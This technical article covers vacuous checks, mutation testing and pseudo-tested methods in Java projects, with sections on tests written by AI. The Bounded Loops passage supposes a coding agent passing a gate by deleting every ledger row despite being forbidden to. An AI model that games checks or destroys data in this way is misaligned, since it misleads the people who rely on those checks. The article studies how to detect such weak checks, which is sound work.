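# Detecting Vacuous Checks in AI-Written Tests, Specifications and Monitors

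## What makes a check vacuous

A vacuous check is a test, specification or monitor that passes no matter how the software behaves, so it cannot reveal a fault. Mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s, finds such checks by breaking the software on purpose and seeing whether anything fails. It matters more now because AI systems write much of the code and many of the checks, from small tests to formal contracts and machine-checked proofs.

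### Tests, contracts and monitors

A test is a short program that runs another program on chosen inputs and then passes or fails. Most tests contain assertions, statements such as "the result equals 180" that must hold for the test to pass. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test's oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. In everyday tests, the assertions are the oracle. A test without assertions still has a crude oracle, since it fails if the program crashes.

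Coverage is the share of a program's code that runs when the tests run. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the outcomes of each decision. Neither depends on the oracle, so coverage stays the same if you remove the comparisons from a test suite and leave only the calls.

A formal contract states in logic the conditions that a piece of code's inputs must meet (the precondition) and the conditions that its results must then meet (the postcondition). A verifier is a program that searches for a proof that the postcondition holds for every input the precondition admits, without running the code. Monitors check systems while they run. *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a monitor that compares a system's events with a specification of the expected behaviour and can act when the two differ. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, considers such monitoring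 particularly useful for systems that outsiders can observe only in part. Tests, contracts and monitors all accept some behaviour and reject the rest, so one definition of vacuity covers all three.

### Vacuity relative to a set of alternatives

No check rejects everything that could go wrong, so a check is vacuous only with respect to something. Let A be a finite set of alternatives, each of them a wrong version of the thing under check. The strength of a check c on A is the share that it rejects:

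strength(c, A) = (number of members of A that c rejects) / (number of members of A)

The check c is vacuous for A if it accepts every member of A, which makes its strength 0. The definition assumes that c accepts the correct version, because otherwise a check that rejected everything would have the maximum strength of 1.

This way of thinking comes from fault-based testing. *A Theory of Fault-Based Testing* (1990) sets the goal as a test set that differentiates a program from each of its alternates, and adds that the alternates can be infinite in number, in which case no finite set of tests may suffice. Testers therefore work with a finite sample, usually of mutants. A mutant is a copy of the program with one deliberate change, such as a < turned into a <= or a deleted statement. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant survives if every test still passes. Wang, Xu and colleagues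 (2025), in *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model*, write the mutation score of a test suite T on a set of mutants M as

μ(T) = |{m ∈ M : T kills m}| / |M|

which is the strength of T with M as the set of alternatives. The match is exact once testers set aside equivalent mutants, which behave just like the original and so are not wrong. In a worked example from *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, removing one such mutant out of four lifts a suite's score from 25% to 33%.

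Mutants are small artificial faults used as stand-ins for real ones. This use rests on two assumptions, set out in *Fault-Based Testing*, that programmers mostly write code textually close to correct code and that tests good enough to catch simple faults also catch complicated ones. Neither assumption is certain. Leith (2026), in *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests*, points out that a higher mutation score tends to go with better fault detection among suites of the same size, but that the score has no validated absolute scale, so nobody can convert 50% into a share of real bugs caught. A score of zero is meaningful without such a scale, because a check that accepts every alternative it exists to reject gives no information about any of them when it passes.

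The set of alternatives can have a single member. *Bounded Loops* (2026) deals with programs that run an AI agent repeatedly until an automatic gate accepts its work, and calls a gate vacuous if its condition holds when the work is missing or empty. In one case, the agent had to repair a ledger whose transactions did not reconcile, and the gate required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. An empty ledger satisfies both conditions, so an agent could pass by deleting every transaction. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but nothing enforced them. Reading the gate line by line would not have exposed the problem, because both requirements are correct. They fail to rule out an empty ledger because a statement about every member of a collection is true when the collection is empty. *Bounded Loops* counts 47 gates with this defect in one system's catalogue,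 and 14 tests in the system's own test suite.

The same gate does reject a ledger that doesn't balance, so it is vacuous only for the deleted ledger and weak on a wider set of alternatives.

### A discount function and three tests

Suppose a shop takes 10% off any price of 100 or more:

```python
def discounted(price):
    if price >= 100:
        return price - price / 10
    return price
```

Three tests each call the function twice, with prices of 200 and 50. The call-only test does nothing with the results. The not-null test asserts that each result is something other than null, the value that stands for "nothing". The exact-value test asserts that the results are 180 and 50. Both branches run in every case, so each test alone reaches 100% line and branch coverage. The four mutants are:

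- **Empty:** the function has no body and returns null.
- **Surcharge:** the minus sign becomes a plus, and 200 turns into 220.
- **No discount:** the function returns every price unchanged.
- **Boundary:** >= becomes >, so a price of exactly 100 gets no discount.

| Mutant | Call-only test | Not-null test | Exact-value test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | survives | killed | killed |
| Surcharge | survives | survives | killed |
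| No discount | survives | survives | killed |
| Boundary | survives | survives | survives |
| Strength | 0/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The call-only test is vacuous for all four mutants. If it were a project's only test of the function, the function would be pseudo-tested, meaning that its tests run it but still pass when its whole body is removed. The not-null test catches only the empty body, so it is vacuous for the three mutants that return a wrong number. Even the exact-value test misses Boundary, because the mutant and the original return the same results for prices of 200 and 50. Adding an assertion that a price of 100 becomes 90 raises the test's strength to 4/4.

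Wang and colleagues found the same gap in tests written by a language model. For a function that validates dates, the model tended to test day 0 and days from 2 upwards but often left out day 1, the only day that could expose a mutant with a shifted lower boundary. For another program in their benchmark, the model's tests reached 100% line and branch coverage but had a mutation score of 4%.

### Four steps to detection

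A test catches a fault only if four things happen in turn. *FLIMs* (2025) names them reachability, infection, propagation and revealability:

1. The faulty code runs.
2. The fault makes the program's state differ from what it should be.
3. The difference travels to an output.
4. The oracle compares that output with something and reports the mismatch.

An older model had only the first three steps. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) credits Ammann and Offutt with adding the fourth, which accounts for a test whose oracle checks only the part of the final state unaffected by the fault.

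Coverage measures only the first step. In the discount example, Boundary completes the first step but not the second, because the function still returns the right results for 200 and 50. When the call-only test runs against Empty, the first three steps occur and the function returns null, but the test doesn't compare that null with an expected value.

The third step matters more in larger programs, where a wrong value can be lost before it reaches the test. Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2019), in *Suggestions on Test Suite Improvements with Automatic Infection and Propagation Analysis*, illustrate this with a Java class for a set that also keeps a version number, which increases with each insertion. One test computes the intersection of {1} and {2} and checks that neither number is in the result. If the method that reports whether a set is empty always returns true, the intersection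 code returns early with an empty set. An empty set is the correct result, so the error never reaches the test. Other faults in the class go undetected because of other steps. If the equality method always returns true, nothing changes, because its only test compares two empty sets. If the version number never increases, the test already holds the object containing the wrong number, but no assertion reads it.

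Vera-Pérez and colleagues examined how often each of these happens in 312 cases from 15 Java projects where tests executed a method and still passed after its body was removed. In 114 cases, removing the body changed no state on the inputs the tests used. In 115, the state changed but the difference never reached the test. In the remaining 83, the difference reached the test but no assertion checked it. Adding an assertion to an existing test would therefore have been enough in only about a quarter of the cases. The others needed a new input or a new test closer to the method.

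A test that something is absent can pass because the software under test is broken. *Doc2Harness* (2026), a benchmark in which language models build the software around a coding agent, includes tests that a forbidden file's contents do not appear. Such a test passes if the software blocked the forbidden read, but also if its reading tool cannot read any file. The benchmark therefore adds positive controls, such as a permitted read that must succeed. If a control fails, all the tests in its group count as failures, even those that passed.

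### Weak, wrong and over-strict checks

An oracle can make two kinds of error. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls them the miss, when a faulty program passes, and the false alarm, when a program that behaved properly fails. A vacuous check misses every alternative in its set, while a weak check, such as the not-null test on the four mutants, rejects some and misses many.

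Wrong checks raise false alarms. An assertion that `discounted(200)` equals 20 rejects correct code because it uses the discount instead of the discounted price. An over-strict check also rejects correct code, but because it tests a detail that nobody requires. If a test requires the result to print as "180.0", the function above passes, while an equally good version that returns the whole number 180 fails. *CodeMidas* (2026), which turns existing code into training tasks for coding agents, uses an agent to find assertions that require exact wording, incidental ordering or a particular internal structure when the task statement doesn't. The agent replaces them with checks on behaviour. For instance, a test may still require a certain type of error, but not a specific error message.

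Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if it accepts only correct behaviour and complete if it accepts all correct behaviour. A vacuous check is therefore complete but about as unsound as possible. Writers on contracts sometimes use these words differently. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores a postcondition for "correctness", meaning no false alarms on executions known to be right, and for "completeness", the share of deliberately altered outputs that it provably rules out. The postcondition "true", which any result satisfies, scores 1.0 for correctness and 0.0 for completeness.

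A missed fault is harder to notice than a false alarm because no test fails and prompts someone to investigate. *Bounded Loops* describes a test for a program that installed a software package. The test ran against a stand-in that always reported a successful installation, whereas many real systems refuse to install packages that way. Its only assertion, that the installer asked for the right version, held throughout. The assertion was "never wrong, only incapable". A wrong check can also go unnoticed if the code contains the same mistake. Leith cites earlier work in which model-written oracles often recorded what the code did instead of what it should have done.

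### When AI writes the checks

Language models write checks faster than people can read them. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, estimates that thousands of lines of working code take minutes to write but days or weeks to validate. Models also often write tests that nobody asked for. In the main project that Leith studied, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a tool from scratch over several weeks, and 78% of the episodes in which it wrote or edited tests were on its own initiative.

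These tests also look thorough. In *Testing with AI Agents*, Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues (2026) found that AI had written 16.4% of the test-adding changes in ten TypeScript projects. The median AI-written test had two assertions, compared with one for human-written tests, and the two kinds of test raised coverage by broadly similar amounts in the three projects where it could be measured. A reviewer cannot learn from assertion counts or coverage gains what the assertions would reject. Yoshimoto and colleagues leave that question to future mutation testing.

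Obviously vacuous tests are rare. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) found that 166 of 261,566 tests written by one model (0.06%) asserted the constant "true". Another 7.2% had no explicit assertion and could fail only by crashing. Weak assertions are more common. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) classes an assertion as weak if it checks only that something exists, that a condition is true or that an object has a certain type. By this definition, 14.63% of assertions written by AI agents were weak, a slightly higher share than in human-written tests.

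Writing more tests does not necessarily help. In *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (2026), novices with a general AI assistant wrote larger test suites than novices whose tool only recommended what to test, but the larger suites showed no statistically significant gain in coverage or fault detection. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) calls test volume a poor measure of assurance and cites a study in which many agent-written tests served more to observe a program than to check it with assertions.

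Leith found the Claude-written tests no weaker than those of Django and Pandas, two large Python projects whose tests are mostly written by people. Tests in all three projects killed between 45% and 53% of mutants of recently changed code. AI authorship differs in its volume and in that one model often writes both the code and its checks. *Bounded Loops* warns that keeping the two in separate files, with separate permissions, does not make their errors independent. Barnes recommends deliberately breaking the code to confirm that the tests fail, especially when a single agent writes both the code and the tests and then judges whether the tests are good enough.

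## Removing whole method bodies

The bluntest way to break a program is to delete the whole body of one of its methods. A method is a function that belongs to a class, the basic unit of a Java program. *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?* (Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner, 2016) introduced the term "pseudo-tested" for methods whose bodies can be deleted without making any test fail, and gave the first count of them.

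Their opening example is a class that stores a number, initially 0. One method adds to the number and another reports whether it is even. The only test adds 6 and asserts that the number is even. The test runs every method, statement and branch, so coverage is 100%, but it would still pass if the adding method did nothing, because 0 is also even.

Replacing a method's whole body with a no-op stub, code that does nothing or returns one fixed value, shows whether any test result depends on that method at all. Each method usually has only one or two such replacements, so the technique cannot show how strong a test suite is in general. It can also be used to grade tests written by an AI system.

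### The first counts

Niedermayr and colleagues examined 14 open-source Java projects, ranging from about 7,000 to 443,000 lines of code. Six of them had unit tests, which each exercise a single method or class. For the other eight, the researchers used only system tests, which run large parts of a program and compare the end result with an expected one. They emptied one method at a time, reran the tests that execute it, and calculated for each project

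r = (number of pseudo-tested methods) / (number of methods emptied and retested)

The results ranged from 1.9% for Apache Commons Lang, a library of general-purpose Java functions, to 71.4% for LittleProxy, a web proxy. The often-quoted range of 6% to 53% covers 12 of the 14 projects. The average was 11.4% in the projects with unit tests and 35.5% in those with system tests.

These rates (r) can be used to adjust a coverage figure. If tests run a share C of a project's methods, then C × (1 − r) is the share that they both run and depend on. Niedermayr and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the part of a project where tests can find faults. For Commons Lang, it is 93.0% × (1 − 0.019), or about 91%, which is close to the coverage figure. For LittleProxy, it is 45.4% × (1 − 0.714), or 13%. They concluded that method coverage is a reasonable approximation of effectiveness for unit tests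 but not for system tests.

Another widely quoted figure, a median of 10.1%, comes from Niedermayr's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Evaluation and Improvement of Automated Software Test Suites*. The dissertation extended the first study to 19 Java projects and found 2,076 pseudo-tested methods, with some in every project. The rate per project ranged from 1.1% to 42.3%, with a mean of 13.7% and a median of 10.1%. Betka and Wagner (2021) repeat the median in *Extreme mutation testing in practice* and credit the dissertation.

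The larger sample also weakens the case against system tests. Projects with integration tests, the dissertation's term for tests that run many parts together, again had a higher mean rate than projects with unit tests (20.2% against 9.9%), but the medians were almost the same (10.1% and 10.2%). Three projects with rates of 26% to 42% raised the mean, so the warning applies to only some projects with integration tests.

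### The detection algorithm

Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues (2018), in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods*, set out the procedure as an algorithm and implemented it in Descartes, an open-source tool for Java. It has five steps:

1. Run the tests and list every method that at least one of them executes.
2. Exclude methods whose removal would reveal little, such as those that only read or set a stored value.
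3. Create the variants. If a method returns nothing, delete its body. If it returns a value, replace the body with a statement that returns a fixed value of the right type.
4. Put one variant at a time into the otherwise unchanged program and run the tests.
5. Report the method as pseudo-tested only if every test passes on every variant. If any test fails on any variant, the method is required.

The fixed values depend on the return type:

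| What the method returns | Variants |
|---|---|
| Nothing (void) | empty body |
| True or false | true; false |
| A whole number | 0; 1 |
| A decimal number | 0.0; 0.1 |
| A single character | a space; "A" |
| Text | empty text; "A" |
| An array | an empty array |
| Any other object | null |

The second step excludes several groups of methods. Some, such as empty methods and those that return a constant, could yield a variant identical to the original. Others are rarely tested by developers, such as deprecated and compiler-generated methods. The step also excludes Java's `hashCode`, which returns a number that collections use to group objects. Its specification requires equal objects to have equal numbers, and as Niedermayr points out, a `hashCode` method that always returns the same number still meets it. A test that rejected such a method would be over-strict.

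Most non-void return types have two variants because one fixed value may happen to be correct. If a method should return true in every test, a variant that returns true will survive however good the tests are, but one that returns false will be wrong. Betka and Wagner call a method partially tested if one variant survives and the other doesn't. Trying more values could only move methods from pseudo-tested to required, so a short list of values tends to overstate the number of pseudo-tested methods.

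Vera-Pérez and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a list that also counts its own changes. Here it is translated from Java into Python:

```python
class VList:
    def __init__(self):
        self.elements = []
        self.version = 0

    def add(self, item):
        self.elements.append(item)
        self.increment_version()

    def increment_version(self):
        self.version += 1

    def size(self):
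        return len(self.elements)

def test_add():
    numbers = VList()
    numbers.add(1)
    assert numbers.size() == 1
```

The test runs all three methods below the constructor. The algorithm gives these results:

| Method | Variant | Test result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `add` | empty body | fails, because the size is 0 | required |
| `increment_version` | empty body | passes | pseudo-tested |
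| `size` | returns 0 | fails | required |
| `size` | returns 1 | passes | required, because the other variant fails |

Without its body, `increment_version` leaves the version number at 0, and no assertion reads that number. The class has no method that returns it, so a developer might have to change the class to test the version number.

The verdict on `add` is also limited, because the method should change both the list and the version number, but the test checks only the list. Niedermayr and colleagues had called a method "tested" if a test fails when its body is removed. Vera-Pérez and colleagues chose "required" instead, because such a failure shows only that the suite checks at least one of the method's effects.

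### The replication

Vera-Pérez and colleagues ran the algorithm on 21 open-source Java projects, most of them not in the 2016 study. The tests executed 32,650 methods, and 28,808 remained after the exclusions. Of these, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested. Every project had some, and the rates ranged from 1% to 46%:

| Project | Methods that tests run | Methods analysed | Pseudo-tested | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
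| SCIFIO (scientific images) | 27% | 158 | 72 | 46% |
| SAT4J (logic solver) | 28% | 585 | 143 | 24% |
| PDFBox (PDF files) | 30% | 2,241 | 473 | 21% |
| JFreeChart (charts) | 50% | 3,496 | 476 | 14% |
| XWiki Rendering (wiki text) | 45% | 2,049 | 239 | 12% |
| AuthZForce (access control) | 47% | 291 | 13 | 4% |
| Commons Lang (general functions) | 80% | 1,889 | 47 | 2% |
| Commons CLI (command lines) | 76% | 141 | 2 | 1% |
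| All 21 projects | 14% | 28,808 | 2,540 | 9% |

The overall rate of 9% is higher than the rate in a typical project. The median was about 4%, and 14 of the 21 projects had a rate of 7% or less. Three large projects (JFreeChart, PDFBox and the version-control library JGit) contain nearly half of all the pseudo-tested methods.

The extreme results have specific causes. In SCIFIO, 62 of the 72 pseudo-tested methods belong to one class and add descriptive data to medical images. The tests run these methods but never check that the data is there. PDFBox produces documents, and some of its results are hard to check without looking at the page. At the other end, Commons CLI and another small library for reading command-line options had two pseudo-tested methods each. Three of those four methods only create an error message.

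Projects whose tests ran a larger share of methods tended to have a lower rate of pseudo-tested methods (correlation −0.67). Vera-Pérez and colleagues think this is because teams that test well tend to both run more of the code and check more of its results. They do not think coverage itself lowers the rate. AuthZForce and XWiki Rendering have almost the same coverage, but XWiki Rendering's rate is three times as high.

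Coverage is even less useful for finding individual methods. In Niedermayr's 19 projects, 79.7% of pseudo-tested methods had full line coverage, so an ordinary coverage report would show them as completely tested. The distance between a test and a method is a better clue. *Is the Stack Distance Between Test Case and Method Correlated With Test Effectiveness?* (Niedermayr and Wagner, 2019) measured this distance as the number of calls on the shortest path from any test to the method, so a method that a test calls directly has a distance of 1. In 21 projects, more distant methods were more likely to be pseudo-tested, with correlations of up to 0.58. In the videoconferencing system Jitsi Meet, for example, 11 tests run the method that looks up a preset video server, but none calls it directly, and all 11 pass when it returns null, according to Increment's *Testing beyond coverage* (2021).

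The replication confirms that pseudo-tested methods are common in well-tested Java projects, but it does not establish a single rate, because the rate depends on the tool. Vera-Pérez and colleagues attribute their lower figures to excluding deprecated methods and adding null and the empty array as return values, neither of which the 2016 study did. Niedermayr's dissertation takes a third approach, creating a valid object of the right type wherever possible. A null is more likely than a valid object to crash the code that receives it, and a crash makes the test fail. JFreeChart had similar rates in the dissertation and the replication (15% and 14%), but the Urban Airship library's rates were 13.3% and 1%. The two studies may also have used different versions of the library.

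All these projects are in Java, and most are open source. Betka and Wagner studied a commercial project from the semiconductor industry with more than 11,000 unit tests. They found that 291 of 2,041 methods (14%) were pseudo-tested.

### When tests catch small edits but miss removal

Tests that miss the removal of a pseudo-tested method's whole body can be expected to miss smaller faults in it too. To check this, Vera-Pérez and colleagues made mutants, each with one small edit, and compared the mutation scores (the share of mutants that the tests detect) for pseudo-tested and required methods. Required methods scored higher in every project, by 52 percentage points on average. The gap was smallest in PDFBox, where pseudo-tested methods scored 32% and required ones 68%. In SCIFIO, the scores were 1% and 84%. The 62 methods that add data to medical images yielded 7,598 mutants, and the tests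 detected none of them.

However, the score for pseudo-tested methods was above zero in every project, and 63 of these methods scored 100%. For those 63, the tests caught every small edit but missed the removal of the whole body.

This is possible because a small edit can crash a program, whereas an empty method does nothing that could crash. One of AuthZForce's methods throws an exception, an error that interrupts the program, if it receives fewer than two arguments. Six tests run the method, always with enough arguments, so removing the check changes nothing in those tests. But one mutant makes the condition always true, so the method throws an exception on valid input and the tests fail without any assertion about the check.

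The most extreme case is a method called `load` in jsoup, a library that reads web pages. The mutation tool made 69 mutants of it, and the tests killed them all because each one crashed the program. The same tests passed when `load` was empty. Most cases are less striking because 34 of the 63 methods had only one or two mutants, so a score of 100% meant little.

According to Niedermayr and Wagner, the idea behind pseudo-testing is that tests that miss the removal of a method's body will also miss subtler changes to it. The gap in mutation scores shows that this usually holds, but `load` is an exception. Its tests have a strength of 1 on the 69 small edits and 0 on the removal. A high mutation score can therefore come entirely from crashes, without any test checking what the method is for. Conversely, the tests for a pseudo-tested method may still catch some faults that crash the program,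 a limit that Niedermayr and colleagues acknowledged in 2016.

### Four faulty tests

Vera-Pérez and colleagues traced eight problems in seven projects to the tests responsible. They also wrote a repair for each of four projects, and the developers accepted all four.

The first repair was to a test in Amazon's software kit for its web services, where the assertion was in the wrong place. A method called `prepareSocket` sets up a network connection and should tell it which security protocols to use. The test gave the method a fake connection and put the assertion inside the fake's method for receiving the protocols. If `prepareSocket` is empty, it never calls that method, so the assertion never runs and the test passes. In the repaired test, the fake only records the protocols, and the test compares them with the expected list after `prepareSocket` finishes. If `prepareSocket` is empty, nothing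 is recorded and the comparison fails.

Commons Codec, a library for encoding text, had a test with no assertion. The test went through pairs of surnames, computed whether the two names had the same code, and stored each result in a variable it never used. Every result should have been true. When the researchers added an assertion, the test failed on its first pair, Meyer and Müller, because the pair was a mistake in the test data. The missing assertion had hidden this mistake and left the method unchecked.

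In Commons IO, the test compared two results with each other instead of with a known answer. The class under test sends everything it receives to two output streams. The test wrote some data and asserted that both streams had the same contents. If the writing method is empty, both streams stay empty and the test still passes. The repaired test also writes the data to a third stream without using the class, and compares both outputs with that. Niedermayr found the same defect in the test of a method that computes a digest, a short code that identifies some data. The test checked that the order of the items made no difference by comparing the digests of the same three letters in two orders. It would also pass if the method always returned an empty digest or always returned "A".

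The fourth test, from Commons Collections, was meant to check that `add` throws an exception on iterators (objects that step through a collection) that do not allow additions. The test called `add` and caught any exception, but did not fail if none was thrown, so it still passed when the body of `add` was removed. The repair adds a line right after the call to make the test fail if `add` returns without throwing an exception. Two `add` methods and four `remove` methods in the library were pseudo-tested this way.

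All four tests would look reasonable in a quick review, and three of them contain sensible code for the case in which the method works. Emptying the method exposes the problem without the researchers having to guess which line is at fault. It also catches assertions that never run because there is no data to check. In Niedermayr's example from Commons Math, a test loops over a sorted array and checks every entry. When the sorting method returns an empty array, the loop has no entries to check and the test passes.

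Seven of the eight problems were in the oracle, and the other was a missing test input. That proportion is probably not typical, because the researchers picked the cases by hand from methods that an existing test class could reach and that return nothing or a boolean. An assertion alone would have been enough in only about a quarter of the 312 removals that Vera-Pérez and colleagues later analyzed.

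The SAT4J solver shows why. Its method `learn`, which 68 tests ran, speeds up the search for a solution without changing the answer, so no assertion about an answer could have caught its removal. The lead developer considered this a serious gap and wrote a more complex test in which the speed-up made a visible difference.

### Which methods deserve a test

Developers do not want to fix every pseudo-tested method. Vera-Pérez and colleagues went through 101 of them in video calls with the lead developers of three projects, and the developers judged 30 to be worth more testing:

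| Project | Methods discussed | Worth more testing |
|---|---|---|
| AuthZForce | 13 (all) | 6 (46%) |
| SAT4J | 35 (a random quarter) | 8 (23%) |
| Spoon (analysis of Java code) | 53 (a random quarter) | 16 (30%) |

The developers had several reasons for leaving the other 71 alone. Some methods only produced log or error messages, and others were rarely used or too simple to need a test of their own. Some mostly passed calls on to another method, where a test would be more useful. Others existed only because a Java interface, a list of methods that a class must provide, required them. Spoon also contained automatically generated code.

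The developers wanted tests for methods that did a central part of a project's work, that much of the code used, or that outside users relied on. AuthZForce's developers also wanted tests for even very short methods that check inputs, because later operations depend on those checks. Some methods met criteria both for and against testing, and the developers then relied on their knowledge of the project. Vera-Pérez and colleagues therefore doubt that a program could choose which methods need tests, and they advise against requiring a project to have no pseudo-tested methods.

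Niedermayr's classification is less reassuring, because nearly half (49.5%) of the 2,076 pseudo-tested methods in the dissertation belonged to application logic, such as calculations and data handling. Another 25% set or returned stored values but also did something more. Niedermayr sorted the methods mainly by name, and a second developer who classified 100 of them largely agreed. The two findings are compatible, because a method can be part of the application logic and still be too simple or too little used to be worth the effort of testing. The developers' answers are better evidence about whether testing is worth the effort, but they come from only three projects whose teams agreed to take part.

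Betka and Wagner found a similar division when they tried to repair the tests for 25 varied methods from the semiconductor project. Eight methods were pseudo-tested because their tests had no assertions, and three because otherwise good tests had left something out. One test, for example, checked the rows of a table but not its header. The other 14 did things that the tests were not about, such as logging. Betka and Wagner suggest that fixing the tests for the first 11 would probably be enough.

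A method that developers consider secondary can still matter. In Commons Collections, more than 900 tests run a method called `ensureCapacity` over 11,000 times, and all of them pass without its body. The method enlarges a hash map, a table for looking up values by key, as the table fills. Increment's article, by two of the researchers behind the replication, warns that breaking it would be catastrophic. The removal test shows only that the tests do not check the map's speed, because a map that never grows can still return the right values, but more slowly. It does not settle whether the tests would catch a fault that lost entries while the map was growing, and the jsoup case shows that they might.

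Even when developers agree that a gap matters, they may not close it. The four teams that received finished repairs accepted them. The other three received only a description of the problem. SAT4J's lead developer improved the tests, Spoon's team opened a general issue for later, and the team behind the data-processing system Flink took no further action. The developers said they gave priority to new features and known bugs.

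The two developers Betka and Wagner interviewed said they would be most likely to fix a pseudo-tested method while writing its tests, and probably wouldn't fix it during a code review. They also said they would have written more or better tests if their coverage reports had highlighted such methods. In their project, counting pseudo-tested lines as uncovered would lower line coverage from 89% to 82%.

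## Tools, running costs and finer changes to the code

Removing whole method bodies creates few mutants, so it takes little machine time, but it cannot reveal gaps in the testing of a method if the tests already fail when its body is removed. Smaller changes to the code reveal those gaps, but they take more machine time and give developers more results to read.

### Descartes and PIT

PIT is a mutation testing tool for Java. It inspects a project, selects the tests to run against each mutant and runs them, while a plug-in called an engine creates the mutants. The default engine, Gregor, edits single instructions. Descartes is an alternative engine for extreme mutation, which replaces whole method bodies. Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry (2018) illustrate the difference in their paper *Descartes* with a method that computes factorials. Descartes makes the method always return 0 or always return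 1, while Gregor's mutants include one that reverses the check for n = 0 and one that adds 1 to the result.

They ran both engines on 21 open-source Java projects, including these:

| Project | Mutants, Descartes | Mutants, Gregor | Time, Descartes | Time, Gregor | Score, Descartes | Score, Gregor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Lang | 3,872 | 30,361 | 2 min | 21 min | 96% | 87% |
| Urban Airship library | 3,082 | 17,345 | 7 min | 12 min | 95% | 81% |
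| SCIFIO | 3,627 | 62,768 | 24 min | 3 h 12 min | 94% | 48% |
| XWiki Rendering | 5,534 | 112,605 | 11 min | 2 h 7 min | 84% | 52% |
| JGit | 7,152 | 78,316 | 1 h 30 min | 16 h 2 min | 90% | 75% |
| Spoon | 4,713 | 43,916 | 2 h 25 min | 56 h 48 min | 92% | 79% |

Gregor made roughly 5 to 20 times as many mutants as Descartes. Descartes took about 8.6 hours to run on all 21 projects and Gregor took about 108, though Spoon alone accounts for more than half of Gregor's total. In the median project, Gregor took seven times as long as Descartes. Running time also depends on the speed of the tests. Descartes made similar numbers of mutants for Commons Lang and SCIFIO, but SCIFIO took about 11 times as long.

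The scores count only mutants that the tests execute, in methods that both engines changed. Descartes scores were higher in every project, and the two engines' scores had a moderate rank correlation of 0.6. A high Descartes score is therefore weak evidence that the tests would catch small edits. In SCIFIO, the tests killed 94% of the whole-body mutants but fewer than half of the small ones.

Each engine also finds gaps in the tests that the other misses or makes hard to see. One pseudo-tested method in the study reports whether a character is allowed in an XML file. Two mutants, "always true" and "always false", are enough to show that no test depends on its result, whereas Gregor made 45 mutants of the same method. Only Gregor exposed a gap in the tests for a subtraction method that rejects the smallest number its type can hold. The tests killed every whole-body mutant but still passed when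 Gregor altered that number in the code, because none of them covers that value.

### Execution and analysis time in an industrial project

Betka and Wagner compared the two engines on their semiconductor project, whose 11,424 unit tests normally finish in 12 seconds. They ran Gregor twice, once with PIT's default set of seven kinds of edit and once with all 66.

| | Descartes | Gregor, default set | Gregor, all edits |
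|---|---|---|---|
| Mutants | 2,706 | 7,989 | 79,350 |
| Survivors | 409 | 2,176 | 23,835 |
| Mutation score | 85% | 73% | 70% |
| Running time | 13 min | 37 min | 4 h 1 min |

PIT took about 0.3 seconds per mutant in each of the first two runs, so Descartes was faster than the default set only because it made a third as many mutants.

The larger saving is in the time people need to deal with the surviving mutants. The 409 survivors from Descartes reduced to 291 pseudo-tested methods. Betka and Wagner assumed five minutes for each repair, which gives about 24 hours of work (3 eight-hour days) for the 291 methods and about 181 hours (23 days) for the 2,176 survivors of the default set. Five minutes is probably optimistic, since some of their own repairs required new methods in the class under test, not just another assertion.

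Several things hindered adoption. Extreme mutation was young, had few implementations and was not widely known. One of the two developers interviewed had heard of mutation testing at university, and neither had used it. Descartes could not highlight pseudo-tested code in a coverage report. A thirteen-minute run is fine in the background but too long for somebody in the middle of writing a test, when a repair is most likely. PIT also splits a test suite into independent chunks, but some of the project's tests depended on each other or tested parallel execution, so Betka and Wagner had to restrict PIT to one thread and remove parallel tests where they could.

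Maintenance later became another obstacle. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn report in *Exploring Pseudo-Testedness* (2024) that the newest version of Descartes at the time (1.3.2) still restricted users to PIT 1.7.0. They used PIT 1.15.6 for their own comparison.

### Deleting one statement at a time

Between the whole body and the single instruction lies the statement. A statement is pseudo-tested if the tests execute it and still pass when it is gone. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2024), in *PSEUDOSWEEP*, give a small example, translated here from Java into Python:

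```python
def format_tag(tag, content):
    html = "<" + tag + ">"
    html += content
    html += "</" + tag + ">"
    return html

def test_format_tag():
    result = format_tag("p", "hello world!")
    assert result.startswith("<p")
    assert result.endswith("/p>")
```

The function is required, because the test fails if the function returns a fixed text such as "A". But if the line that adds the content is deleted, the function returns `<p></p>`, which satisfies both assertions. The test doesn't detect that the text the function was supposed to format is missing, and neither a coverage report nor removing whole function bodies would reveal this gap.

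PseudoSweep, their tool for Java, finds such lines by running the tests with one statement switched off at a time. It wraps every statement in a condition that controls whether the statement runs, so the project needs compiling only once. Where deleting a statement would stop the program from compiling, the tool puts in a default value.

Maton and colleagues applied it to four Apache Commons libraries and 23 projects chosen at random from Maven Central, the main public repository of Java packages. The tests executed 50,178 statements, of which 722 (1.4%) were pseudo-tested. Nearly half of these (350) were inside required methods, where extreme mutation would have missed them. Commons Codec and Commons Math contained 244 of the 350, and 14 projects had none. The counts also include partially tested statements.

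The most striking case is the `Caverphone2` class in Commons Codec, which turns a name into a code for how it sounds by applying a long series of text replacements, such as "trough" to "trou2f". Twelve tests cover every statement of the encoding method, and the method is required. Yet 23 of its 63 statements can each be deleted individually without causing a test to fail.

Ordinary mutation testing would not have helped much here. With its default edits, PIT made only three mutants of that method, and the tests killed two of them. The default edits do not alter calls that return a value, and the method is mostly such calls. PIT has an optional edit for them, but according to its documentation, that edit is unstable and may create equivalent mutants.

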